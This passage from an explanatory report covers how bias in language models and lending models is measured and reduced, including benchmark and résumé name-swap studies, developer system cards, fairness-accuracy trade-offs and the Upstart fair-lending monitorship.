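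An employer still knows who its own applicants are, so if it uses a language model to answer "interview" or "reject", it can calculate selection rates and impact ratios. *Impossibility results for fair representations* points out that the methods that do achieve fairness have access to data from the population in question, and proves that a fairness guarantee requires this access. The argument therefore rules out certifying a model as fair in general, but a company can usefully test one model for one job using its own applicants.

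Anthis and colleagues mostly agree. They recommend tests tied to specific uses and harms, and want developers to share information about how people use their models. They also think AI could run far more tests than people could, for example by simulating users or grading answers, though the grading model may have the same blind spots as the model it grades. They acknowledge that they didn't develop their claims mathematically, and that nobody has measured how far a model could satisfy the criteria in practice. It therefore seems too strong to call anything except the general guarantee "impossible".

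### Question benchmarks

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) is a popular test that gets around the lack of correct answers by using questions written for the purpose. To create the test, Parrish and colleagues (*BBQ*, 2021) wrote templates by hand, each inspired by a documented bias, and filled in different groups to make 58,492 examples. These cover nine characteristics and two combinations of them, according to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025).

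*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) gives an example that works like this:

1. The model reads that a board meeting couldn't start on time because a man and a woman were late. It has to say who the secretary was, and can choose the man, the woman or "unknown". The right answer is "unknown".
2. The model then reads that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking notes. The right answer is now the man.
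3. The tester calculates the share of right answers in each setting, and checks whether the other answers lean towards the stereotype.

Without the second step, a model could get a perfect score by answering "unknown" to every sensitive question. Each template also has two questions, one negative and one non-negative. *BharatBBQ* (2025) explains that a model with a stereotype will pick different groups for the two questions, whereas a model that picks the same group both times may just prefer a particular word.

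The bias score runs from −100 to 100. A score near zero can mean that a model leans little either way or that it makes many mistakes that cancel out, so the score is only informative alongside the accuracy figures.

BBQ takes little compute to run, and its scores are easy to compare across models. Stereotypes vary by country, so *BharatBBQ* adapts the benchmark for India. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) notes that BBQ has no section dedicated to professions. A model that declines to guess who the secretary was when the text doesn't say may still favor one of two applicants with identical qualifications, so a high BBQ score is weak evidence that a model would be fair in hiring.

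### Studies of real conversations

OpenAI's researchers started instead from what people ask chatbots to do. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, define first-person fairness as fairness to the person using the chatbot, as opposed to the people it might judge. They drew on 1.1 million English prompts from paying ChatGPT users, from late 2023 to early January 2024, and tested six models. The main test had four steps:

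1. A language model sorted prompts into 66 common tasks, such as writing a résumé. These covered about a third of all prompts.
2. The chatbot answered the same prompt twice, once for a user with a name like Mary and once for a user with a name like John.
3. A second language model read both answers without knowing who got which. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round.
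4. The researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones.

The subtraction matters because chatbots can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a chatbot suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, Mary will get teaching and John engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25%, Mary will get engineering and John teaching, so the net rate is zero.

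For random prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in every model. The rate was highest for story writing, at over 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo. No other model averaged above 1% on any task. Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers, seemed to reduce bias a lot, because the same models had shown 3 to 12 times as much before it. The quality of answers did not differ significantly by gender or race.

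These results are reassuring for ordinary chat, but the test has limits. The grading model agreed closely with human raters on gender but less closely on race. The test changes only the user's name and not the prompt, so it misses any bias that comes from how different groups write or what they ask about. Small changes in wording can also affect the results. In one example, a request for "5" projects got different answers depending on the user's name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

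Outsiders can reuse the method but can't check the figures, because the conversations are private.

### Identical résumés with different names

When a language model screens résumés, researchers can count its decisions. They can therefore test it as human employers have long been tested, by sending identical applications under different names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 for racial bias in hiring. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States and made four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen. The researchers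 tested for gender bias in the same way on 13 of the models.

Across 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo output "yes" for only the white candidate in 953 and for only the Black candidate in 443. Pairs with matching answers don't affect the gap, so it is 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. That is larger than the 1.6-point gap in favor of white names in a field experiment with Fortune 500 employers.

None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names, and most favored Black names. The table shows some of the results:

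| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The gaps of less than half a point in this table are not statistically significant after a correction for testing many models. The largest racial gap was 3.01 points in favor of Black names, for Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest gender gap was 5.80 points in favor of women, for Claude 3 Haiku.

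The net gap can hide a lot of arbitrary treatment. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 15% of pairs, but most of these differences cancelled out. The model may have been reacting to individual names rather than to race, but that distinction probably doesn't matter to an applicant who loses an interview because of their name.

The panel includes only one model from 2023, which is not enough to conclude that all models from that year favored white men. Many of the later models are small and cheap, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the newest OpenAI models, though employers might leave it on.

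### Adding a realistic job context

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether a model that passes a simple test still passes when the instructions look more like an employer's. The researchers changed the names on 111 real IT résumés and told each model in one of four ways not to discriminate. These instructions worked in the simple setting, where the gaps were close to zero.

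They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, keeping the instructions against discrimination the same. Mistral Small's gap in favor of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. When given Meta's description and asked for a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but returned when the models were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and always favored Black and female candidates.

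Removing names from résumés may not solve this bias problem. The researchers added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés, using either a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. Models favored the candidates from the Black colleges. The colleges may differ in other ways, such as prestige, but a fix aimed at race reduced the gap, which suggests race was at least part of the reason.

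Reading the models' explanations didn't help either. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on a résumé when the name changed, none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

The fix changes the model's internal values as it reads:

1. The researchers give the model texts about people of different races and average its internal values for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a "race direction".
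2. They find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
3. When the model reads a real résumé, they move its internal values to that midpoint. If white names average 3 and Black names average 1, every candidate gets 2.

In symbols, v′ = v − (v·u − b)u, where v is the list of internal values, u is the direction (scaled to length 1) and b is the midpoint. The method does the same for gender. It cut the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test, and usually to under 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

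Karvonen and Marks's edit partly answers Anthis and colleagues, who argued that developers couldn't remove information about sex for one task without harming others. The edit doesn't require retraining the model, so a company could switch it on for résumé screening and leave it off for medical questions. However, Karvonen and Marks only showed that it makes decisions less sensitive to race and gender cues. They didn't test whether real groups of applicants would be selected at equal rates.

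### Why the results disagree

The two résumé studies mostly found racial gaps in the same direction for recent models, but the largest gap is 3 points in one and around 12 in the other. Different instructions probably explain much of this discrepancy. Gao and colleagues gave the models a company name, job title and location, but didn't describe the company's culture or tell the models to be highly selective. The studies also used different models and résumés.

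A bias test will also find almost no gap between groups if the model accepts or rejects nearly everyone. If a certain name adds one point to a candidate's score out of 100, it changes the decision only for candidates within a point of the cutoff. Few candidates will be that close when nearly all of them fall on one side of it. Karvonen and Marks ran into this problem when Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the top-10% instruction, and they had to use an older Claude model for that test.

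A gap in percentage points can be hard to interpret because its meaning depends on how common the positive outcome is. In a 2004 experiment with human employers, a gap of 3.2 points meant 50% more callbacks for white-sounding names, because callbacks were rare. If a model selected 80% of one group and 77% of the other, a similar gap, the impact ratio would be 0.96.

It's less clear why the direction changed after GPT-3.5-turbo. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training first overcorrected for bias in the original text, then became more accurate. That fits the pattern, but they didn't examine the training. To test whether Meta's language about diversity was responsible instead, Karvonen and Marks deleted it, and the gaps stayed about the same size.

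Real applicants' résumés differ in more than names, so neither study shows what would happen to them. A name swap, like any test that changes only one attribute, misses disparities that come from the rest of the application, and it would probably have missed those at pymetrics.

### What the developers publish

Developers usually release a new model with a system card or model card, a document that describes its tests and limitations. At a White House meeting in 2023, Google and other leading AI companies agreed to publish reports on major new models. Google agreed that the reports should discuss effects on "societal risks such as fairness and bias", Fortune (2025) reported.

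OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports one bias test, a version of first-person fairness. The test uses over 600 prompts that produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. It compares the answers given to users with male and female names, but doesn't compare races. OpenAI chose prompts about ten times as difficult as normal use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in practice. That factor may be wrong for a new model, which could show bias on different prompts than GPT-4o-mini did. The GPT-5.5 card also lists first-person fairness under bias.

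A June 2026 system card from Anthropic lists three tests under "bias and integrity": political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. The first checks, for example, whether a model writes a long defence of one political position but only a single sentence for the opposing one. Anthropic reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and has published the method and data so that others can repeat the test.

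Google reports less detail. The summaries of safety results in Google DeepMind's 2026 model cards, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, cover safety, tone and unjustified refusals but don't mention differences between demographic groups. The cards also give scores as changes from the previous model, so readers can't tell how well that model scored.

None of the bias tests that OpenAI and Anthropic list in these cards measures hiring or lending decisions, possibly because developers don't intend their models to make such decisions alone. Eloundou and colleagues wrote in 2024 that OpenAI's policies prohibited certain high-stakes automated decisions affecting people's rights or well-being. But an employer that wants a model to help screen applicants can't rely on these tests to show that it would do so fairly.

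### Who can test what

The developer knows how it trained the model and can change the model, but can't foresee every set of instructions users will give it. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, a few paragraphs from a careers page were enough to create a large gap, and no developer could test every company's careers page in advance.

The deployer, such as an employer, knows its applicants and its instructions but can't see how the model was trained and usually can't change its internals. Karvonen and Marks applied their fix only to models whose internals are public. An employer that rents GPT or Claude over the internet would need the developer to apply it. Often a vendor between the developer and the employer writes the instructions and sells the finished screening tool. Each company can then assume that another has done the testing, regardless of which one is legally liable.

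A model update can make an earlier test useless. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the racial gap went from 2.12 points in favor of white names in GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.61 points in favor of Black names in GPT-4o-mini, and to roughly zero in GPT-5.4-mini. An employer that had adjusted its cutoffs to offset the first gap would have made the second one worse. A model can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions and may differ from those published at launch.

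Employers can at least repeat the name test easily. If a model behaves like GPT-3.5-turbo, about 1,000 pairs of fictitious résumés give an 80% chance of detecting its racial gap. To detect a gap of the same size in real selection rates, an employer would need about 8,700 applicants per group, if the model selects around half of them. By the time a typical employer had that many applicants, it would probably be using a different model.

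## Does making a model fairer cost accuracy or profit?

A test with fictitious résumés costs an employer very little. Acting on the result can cost more if the fairer model is worse at picking good workers or borrowers. Whether the fairer model has to be worse depends mostly on how good the company's current model is.

### What a fairness requirement costs a lender

A fairness requirement rules out some of the models a company could otherwise use, so it can't raise the highest profit achievable on the same data. It leaves that profit unchanged if one of the most profitable models already meets the requirement, and otherwise lowers it.

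Suppose a repaid loan earns a bank 10 and a default loses it 40. A loan with repayment probability p then earns, on average,

10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40,

which is zero at p = 0.8. If the bank cares only about profit, it approves everyone above 0.8. Say this gives it 1,000 loans with an average probability of 0.9. Each earns 5 on average, for a total of 5,000. To raise one group's selection rate, the bank then approves 200 more of that group's members, whose probabilities run evenly from 0.75 to 0.8. They average 0.775, so each loan loses 1.25, and the 200 loans together cost the bank 250, or 5% of its profit.

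The cost is small at first because people just below the cutoff are almost good enough, but it grows quickly with each extra loan. The next 200 people might average 0.725 and lose the bank another 750. Doubling the number of extra loans would therefore quadruple the cost, to a fifth of the profit.

The effect on profit also depends on the method used to make the model fairer. In the earlier example with two groups of 1,000 applicants, the bank made 1,400 loans, of which 90% were repaid, so at these prices it would earn 7,000. It then equalized the false positive rates with a lottery in group B, which turned 20 approvals into refusals and 120 refusals into approvals. Refusing the 20 would forgo 100 in profit, and lending to the 120 would lose 3,900, because only 18 of them would repay. The bank's profit would therefore fall from 7,000 to 3,000.

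A bank can also lose money without losing any accuracy. If it approves ten more good payers and ten more defaulters, it makes as many mistakes as before but earns 300 less. A study that finds no loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show that a lender could make its model fairer without losing money.

### When the cost shrinks or disappears

The argument about ruling out models assumes that the data are correct and fixed, and that the company already has the best model it could get from them. Often at least one of these assumptions is false.

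The records used to measure a model's accuracy may be biased. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each would do it well. Past managers underrated women, so the records wrongly label 15 of the 50 good women as bad workers, but are otherwise correct. A model that reproduces the records scores 100% on them, but it rejects those 15 women, so its true accuracy is 92.5%. A model that picks all 100 good workers is 100% accurate, but scores only 92.5% on the records. The company would think the fairer model was 7.5 points less accurate, when it was actually 7.5 points more accurate.

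The data may also be poor for one group. Credit reports contain less information about historically disadvantaged groups (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024, *Modernizing Fair Lending*), so lenders are worse at predicting which members of those groups would repay. Better data can help the lender and the good payers it used to refuse, but it won't necessarily narrow the gap in approval rates. If 82% of a group's members repay, a lender that knows little about them would approve them all, and with better data it would refuse the riskier ones.

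Finally, the company's model may not be the best available. Upstart, whose software assesses loan applicants with machine learning, says that its model approves 116% more Black applicants than a traditional model would, at interest rates 36% lower, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024). Even if Upstart's own figures are right, they show only that a lender can improve both fairness and performance by replacing an old model, which is easier than making a good model fairer without losing accuracy or profit.

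A company may not need better technology to make a model fairer without losing accuracy. Training usually involves random choices, such as which records the model learns from and in what order. If a developer repeats the training, the new model may be about as accurate as the old one but make different decisions about many people, and its disparity may be larger or smaller. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

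Companies sometimes argue that a disparity is unavoidable because the groups' base rates differ. Laufer and colleagues worked out when that is true. In the two-group example, a bank that knew exactly who would repay would approve 800 people in group A and 600 in group B, and earn 14,000. Its least costly way to equalize the selection rates would be to turn away 200 good payers in group A, reducing its earnings to 12,000. The difference in base rates therefore forces a trade-off only on a bank that earns more than 12,000. The bank in the example earns 7,000, so it can't use base rates alone to justify its disparity.

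A lender may still be unable to find a fairer model that earns as much, because the calculation allows for perfect knowledge of who will repay, which real application forms don't contain. Laufer and colleagues warn that their result doesn't guarantee that such models are always available or easy to find.

### Evidence from public services and census data

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) measured the trade-off in four settings where an organization can help only a limited number of people or projects. Its models predicted which people with mental health needs in Johnson County, Kansas, would return to jail, which apartment buildings in San Jose had serious safety violations, which students in El Salvador would drop out, and which school fundraising projects would fail. The first three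 settings came from work with government agencies.

The ordinary models had large gaps in true positive rates. In Johnson County, the rate was about 50% higher for white people than for others. In El Salvador, the disparity between students who were old for their grade and other students was as large as 250%. The researchers gave each group its own cutoff so that the true positive rates matched and the total number selected stayed the same. They set the cutoffs on one period's data and tested them on a later period. Disparities fell substantially, and precision (here, the share of selected cases that were at risk) changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

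Precision probably fell little because the cutoffs mostly moved places between people with similar risks. Suppose the county moves 50 of its 500 places from white to Black residents. If 50% of those who lose a place would return to jail without the program, and 48% of those who gain one, the program reaches one fewer person who would return, which lowers precision by 0.2 percentage points.

Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that making a model fairer would reduce accuracy more in programs with more places to give out, or where the model's predictions are much worse for one group.

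Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared fairness-aware methods on a much larger scale. They trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, five of them from a US census survey, and measured accuracy against equalized odds. They mainly asked whether complicated methods that change the data or the training do any better than setting a separate cutoff for each group.

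Earlier comparisons had often been misleading, because one method started from a better model than another or reached a different level of equality. Cruz and Hardt corrected for this as follows:

1. They took each trained model, including the ones trained to be fair, and chose whatever group cutoffs made it most accurate, ignoring fairness. This showed how good its underlying scores were.
2. They picked the model that was most accurate after this step.
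3. They adjusted that one model's cutoffs to reach each level of equality, and compared it with all the other models at the same level.

On every dataset, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. The most accurate models still tended to have large gaps in error rates, and the complicated methods didn't improve this trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Some models trained for fairness were more accurate on new data than ordinary ones, possibly because their training used far more computation.

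This is a strong argument for the simple method if a company is allowed to use group membership in its decisions. A company that isn't allowed to, such as a US lender, has to look for a fairer model that applies the same rule to everyone, and it may have to accept a worse trade-off.

### How companies search for a fairer model

The search for a less discriminatory alternative usually goes like this:

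1. The company measures its current model's disparity and decides how much performance it is willing to lose.
2. It trains many alternatives. It may repeat the training with different random choices, drop some of the inputs, change the model's settings or try other types of model.
3. It discards the alternatives that perform too badly.
4. It picks the one with the smallest disparity among the rest, and tests it on data that it hasn't used so far.

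*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of fair-lending programs, found that practices vary widely. A few participants described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the target. Participants also complained that regulators had never said exactly how to test for disparities. Most searches cover only one type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different types as well, using mortgage lending as its example.

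There are more systematic methods for simple models. Laufer and colleagues describe one by Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, which uses mathematical optimization to find alternatives among linear scoring models while limiting both false positives and false negatives. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always works. But they also proved that a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model very close to the least discriminatory one. A company can therefore reasonably say that it couldn't find the least discriminatory model, but that is a poor excuse for missing a large improvement.

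Retraining a model with random variations can change its disparities much more than its accuracy. Hays and colleagues trained about four million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. For a given dataset and type of model, the gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. The biggest exception was one type of mortgage model, where choosing the model with the smallest gap might reduce accuracy by about 5%.

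After about 60 models, each further one reduced the gap by only a few hundredths of a point on average. A real company wouldn't know this in advance, so their stopping rule calculates a limit from the models trained so far. With 95% confidence, after t models the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most

1 − (20(t − 1) + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

After 101 models this is 7.3%. If the best model has a gap of 5 points, another model could remove at most all 5, so training one more would reduce the gap by at most 0.37 points on average. This limit is conservative, and in the experiments the rule often led to training tens of models more than necessary.

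Commercial lenders may find less variety among their models than Hays and colleagues, who trained on samples of 3,000 people. A lender may have millions of records, and models trained on more data tend to be more alike.

### Do the gains hold on new data?

If a company picks the fairest of 100 models, part of the apparent improvement will usually be luck. Laufer and colleagues tested how much of it survives. They repeatedly drew up to 100 models from a pool of 10,000, picked the one with the smallest disparity on one set of data, and measured it on another. On a well-known dataset about income, the improvement held up. The table shows the results when they varied the models by retraining them on random samples:

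| Type of model | Change in disparity (points) | Change in utility (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Random forest | −1.0 | +1.2 |

Utility here is the true positive rate minus a penalty for false positives. The random forest started with the highest utility, and it became fairer while its utility rose further.

On a German credit dataset, which has only 1,000 people and had a tiny initial disparity, none of the improvements were statistically significant. The search picked the model that was fairest on new data less than 2% of the time, hardly better than choosing one of the 100 models at random. A company searching in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, so Laufer and colleagues doubt that courts should punish companies merely for rejecting one.

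Plaintiffs can also exploit a model's lucky results on existing data. With enough freedom in designing a model, anyone can build one that looks perfect on that data by memorizing the right answer for each person, but it would be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask how an alternative model is likely to perform in future.

Lenders face a further difficulty because they learn only whether the applicants they approved repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists in this situation. The default conclusion is that none exists, so with little data the test will tend to favor the existing model.

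### The Upstart monitorship

Nearly all of these experiments use public data. The most detailed public account of a search on a lender's own data comes from Upstart, whose model assesses and prices personal loans for banks and investors.

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, criticized lenders for using information about applicants' education. It argued that people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges paid more for loans than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart, one of the lenders, disputed this. But that December it reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. American Banker reports that Upstart paid for the work.

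Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as other colleges.

The monitor first checked whether any single input was a close stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age. It found no evidence that one was, though its method couldn't rule out that several inputs together were. It then compared outcomes, and looked for a fairer model if a group's impact ratio was below 0.90, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule, and the gap was statistically significant. Only Black applicants' approval rates met both conditions. Gaps in interest rates were too small to trigger a search.

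Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the third of four public reports, describes how the monitor searched for a fairer model. It tried many combinations of inputs and settings, and compared the resulting models on Upstart's own measure of error, which covers both defaults and early repayments. The measure's details are confidential, but lower scores are better. The current model's average score had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor decided to accept a fairer model if its average score was no more than 10 points higher than the current model's, and if it didn't create or worsen serious disparities for other groups.

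Two candidates stood out:

| Compared with Upstart's current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error (points) | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models raised approval rates for Black applicants. Model 4 raised them more and brought every group's impact ratio to at least 0.90, but its error was too high for the monitor to recommend it. Model 2's error was within the limit, and it predicted defaults as well as the current model did. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had already switched to a newer model, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions.

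Upstart earns a fee on each loan an applicant accepts, so both alternatives would have directly increased its income. The banks and investors that fund the loans would have borne the losses and might then have taken their money elsewhere.

The estimated losses are uncertain. They assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right, which makes any model that disagrees with it look less profitable. The monitor had evidence that the current model predicted too many defaults. The estimate also left out refused applicants who would have repaid. Even so, a loss of 3.6% of profit might matter, and these are some of the only public figures on what a fairer model might cost a real lender.

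### How much lost accuracy is acceptable?

Upstart rejected the 10-point limit and wanted to compare the two models' errors on the same loans. Suppose the current model's errors on five sets of loans are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and a fairer model's error is exactly 5 points higher on each. The current model's average error is 500, with a standard error of about 7. The fairer model's average is 505, which is within one standard error, so the monitor would accept it. Upstart would reject it because it was worse on all five sets.

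Upstart's comparison is the better way to test whether one model is less accurate than another, but it doesn't show whether a 5-point difference matters. The monitor argued that Upstart already accepts this much uncertainty whenever it releases a model, so a loss within the same range can't be very important to the business.

That argument has a weakness, because the range depends on how the company tests its models. Upstart's own procedure used at least 15 test sets instead of 5, and the monitor calculated that this would shrink the range to about 5 points. Using more test sets would not change how much an extra point of error costs investors. Model 2 would still have barely passed under the narrower limit.

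The monitor also tested whether a difference in error lasts. It trained simplified versions of the current model and a fairer one on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from early 2019, it was 0.4 points higher, and the fairer model did better on two of the five subsets. This suggests that small differences measured during development may not matter much later. But the monitor had used data up to early 2021 to choose which inputs to drop from the fairer model, which may have biased the comparison in that model's favor.

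A company's own habits may be a better guide to how much accuracy loss matters. Upstart typically didn't replace a model unless the new one reduced error by at least 1 point, so it would struggle to argue that a smaller loss matters. Some lenders reason similarly. If they would tolerate, say, a 5% drop in performance before rebuilding a model, they may accept the same drop for a fairer one.

Regulators have sometimes expected companies to give up some income. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* notes that in investigations of Honda's and Toyota's finance companies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau identified alternative pricing policies that would all have reduced the lenders' interest revenue. But the Bureau had found no legitimate business need for the existing policies, so those cases provide little evidence of how much accuracy a useful model would lose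 by being made fairer.

### How the monitorship ended

The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. The two sides never agreed on how much accuracy a fairer model could lose.

Upstart proposed its own search method, based on adversarial training. Citing operating costs, it planned to use this method to reduce disparities only when a group's impact ratio was below 0.80. It would use a more traditional search for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90. Upstart said its approach could bring substantial improvements, but the monitor didn't check this because the monitorship was ending.

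Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit program, which US law permits for disadvantaged groups. It would have offered some applicants lower interest rates based on their neighborhood, if the lending partners agreed to take part. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on or endorse it.

In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), Upstart's head of government affairs, Nat Hoopes, said that the company's measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's. Hoopes told American Banker that bank regulators had given no sign that they were comfortable with less accurate default predictions. Stephen Hayes, who led the monitor's legal team, replied that if you treat half a percent on a performance measure as the difference between profit and loss, you're "probably kidding yourself".

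Relman Colfax warned that if a fairer model has to perform exactly as well as the current one, companies will rarely adopt one, and testing could become "window-dressing". This seems right about the incentives, because a company has already tuned its current model to do well on its chosen measure, so most alternatives will look at least slightly worse. In Relman Colfax's experience, some loss of measured performance is common. But a standard that allows some loss needs a limit, and Relman Colfax couldn't point to a court or regulator that had set one.

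### When a smaller gap helps nobody

A company can narrow the gap between two groups by treating the better-off group worse. Suppose a bank approves 80% of applicants in group A and 60% in group B. If it cuts group A's approval rate to 75%, the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.80 and the bank satisfies the four-fifths rule. Fifty of every thousand applicants in group A lose their loans, and nobody in group B gains one. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many object that equality achieved this way is no improvement.

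Some fairness criteria encourage it. Cruz and Hardt explain that strictly requiring equalized odds can mean making some decisions at random, which keeps the model less accurate than it could be for every group but one. The lottery in the lending example lowered accuracy for group B because the model was worse at spotting defaulters in group A.

One response is to tolerate a small gap in error rates between groups. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a gap of up to 5 percentage points removed any need for random decisions. Another response is to use the gap only as a warning that the model works badly for one group, and then improve the model or its data. Cruz and Hardt note that some researchers prefer this to equalizing error rates directly.

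The objection also has less force when places are limited. If a county can help only 500 people, the person who loses a place may still have a complaint, but someone else gets that place. By contrast, nobody benefits directly if a city wrongly investigates more Dutch welfare applicants to match the rate for everyone else.

Giving more people loans doesn't always help them either. Caro and colleagues warn that a lender could equalize approval rates by approving members of a disadvantaged group at random, which would harm the ones who default. Even with the careful lender at the start of this section, about 155 of the 200 extra borrowers would repay and 45 would default. Neither the impact ratio nor the bank's profit measures whether the group is better off, which depends on how much the loans help the 155 and how badly default hurts the 45.

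The Upstart alternatives don't look like levelling down, because they raised both the approval rate for Black applicants and the total number of accepted loans. An impact ratio alone wouldn't have shown this. To tell whether a change has helped anyone, an outsider needs each group's approval rate before and after the change, and preferably the group's default rate too.

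## What do fairness tests and fixes cost to build and keep running?

Relman Colfax monitored Upstart's lending model for about three years. Few companies could give every model that much attention, but even a modest fairness program takes staff time before a model's release and for as long as the company uses it. The company has to pay for this work even if the fairer model is just as accurate and profitable.

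### One model from start to finish

Suppose the bank in the lending example builds a new model. If it takes fairness seriously, its staff will have to do roughly the following:

1. They choose which groups to compare, which criterion to use and how large a gap would require action. Engineers can't do this well without lawyers and people who know the lending business.
2. They find or estimate applicants' race, get permission to use it and restrict who can see it.
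3. They calculate the rates for each group and investigate any gaps.
4. If a gap is too large, they change the data, the training or the cutoffs. Then they test again, including for groups that the fix wasn't meant to help.
5. Lawyers check whether the fix itself uses a protected attribute unlawfully.
6. After release, staff repeat the tests on real decisions. They can calculate selection rates immediately, but may wait years to learn who repaid.
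7. When the bank retrains the model, its scores change, so the old results and cutoffs no longer apply. Staff go back to step 3, or to step 1 if the bank now lends to different kinds of customers.

The calculations in step 3 are usually quick, and most of the time goes into the work around them. In Bloomberg Government's *New York City's AI Hiring Bias Law Creates Hurdles for Companies* (2023), Victoria Lipnic, a former acting chair of the EEOC who had joined an auditing firm, said that a bias audit could take a couple of weeks, or longer if the auditor had to keep going back to the employer for data. Legal work can start before the audit. DLA Piper advises New York employers to review all their hiring and promotion software with a lawyer and determine how much weight they give each tool's output in practice.

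Testing takes more work when a company has many models. If a bank has 200 models, retrains each one four times a year and spends two working days on each round of tests, it needs 1,600 days of work a year, or about seven full-time employees. Fixing any problems the tests find would take more time. The bank also can't use the same test for every model, because the models can harm people in different ways. A fraud model mainly harms people by wrongly flagging them, a loan model by wrongly refusing them, and a marketing model by never showing them an offer.

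### What toolkits automate

Free toolkits save a lot of programming. Two of the best known are Fairlearn, which Microsoft started and volunteers now maintain, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360). AIF360 offered more than 70 metrics and nine methods for reducing bias when *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) studied the two toolkits. The methods include reweighing and adversarial training, according to *OxonFair* (2024), which presents another toolkit.

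If the bank supplies each applicant's group, decision and outcome, either toolkit can calculate the common fairness metrics in seconds. The bank still has to decide which groups and metrics matter, whether its records are accurate and how large a gap it will accept. It also has to know which methods are legal. A US lender would probably break the law by setting a separate cutoff for each race, though this takes only a few lines of code. IBM itself recommends AIF360 only for a narrow range of problems, in which a model allocates something or assesses risk and the protected attributes are well defined.

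### How people use them

Deng and colleagues watched 11 practitioners try Fairlearn and AIF360 for the first time. All of them had dealt with fairness problems at work. They had to use data on about 650 Portuguese students to build a model that predicted who needed extra tutoring, then use a toolkit to make it fairer while describing their thoughts aloud.

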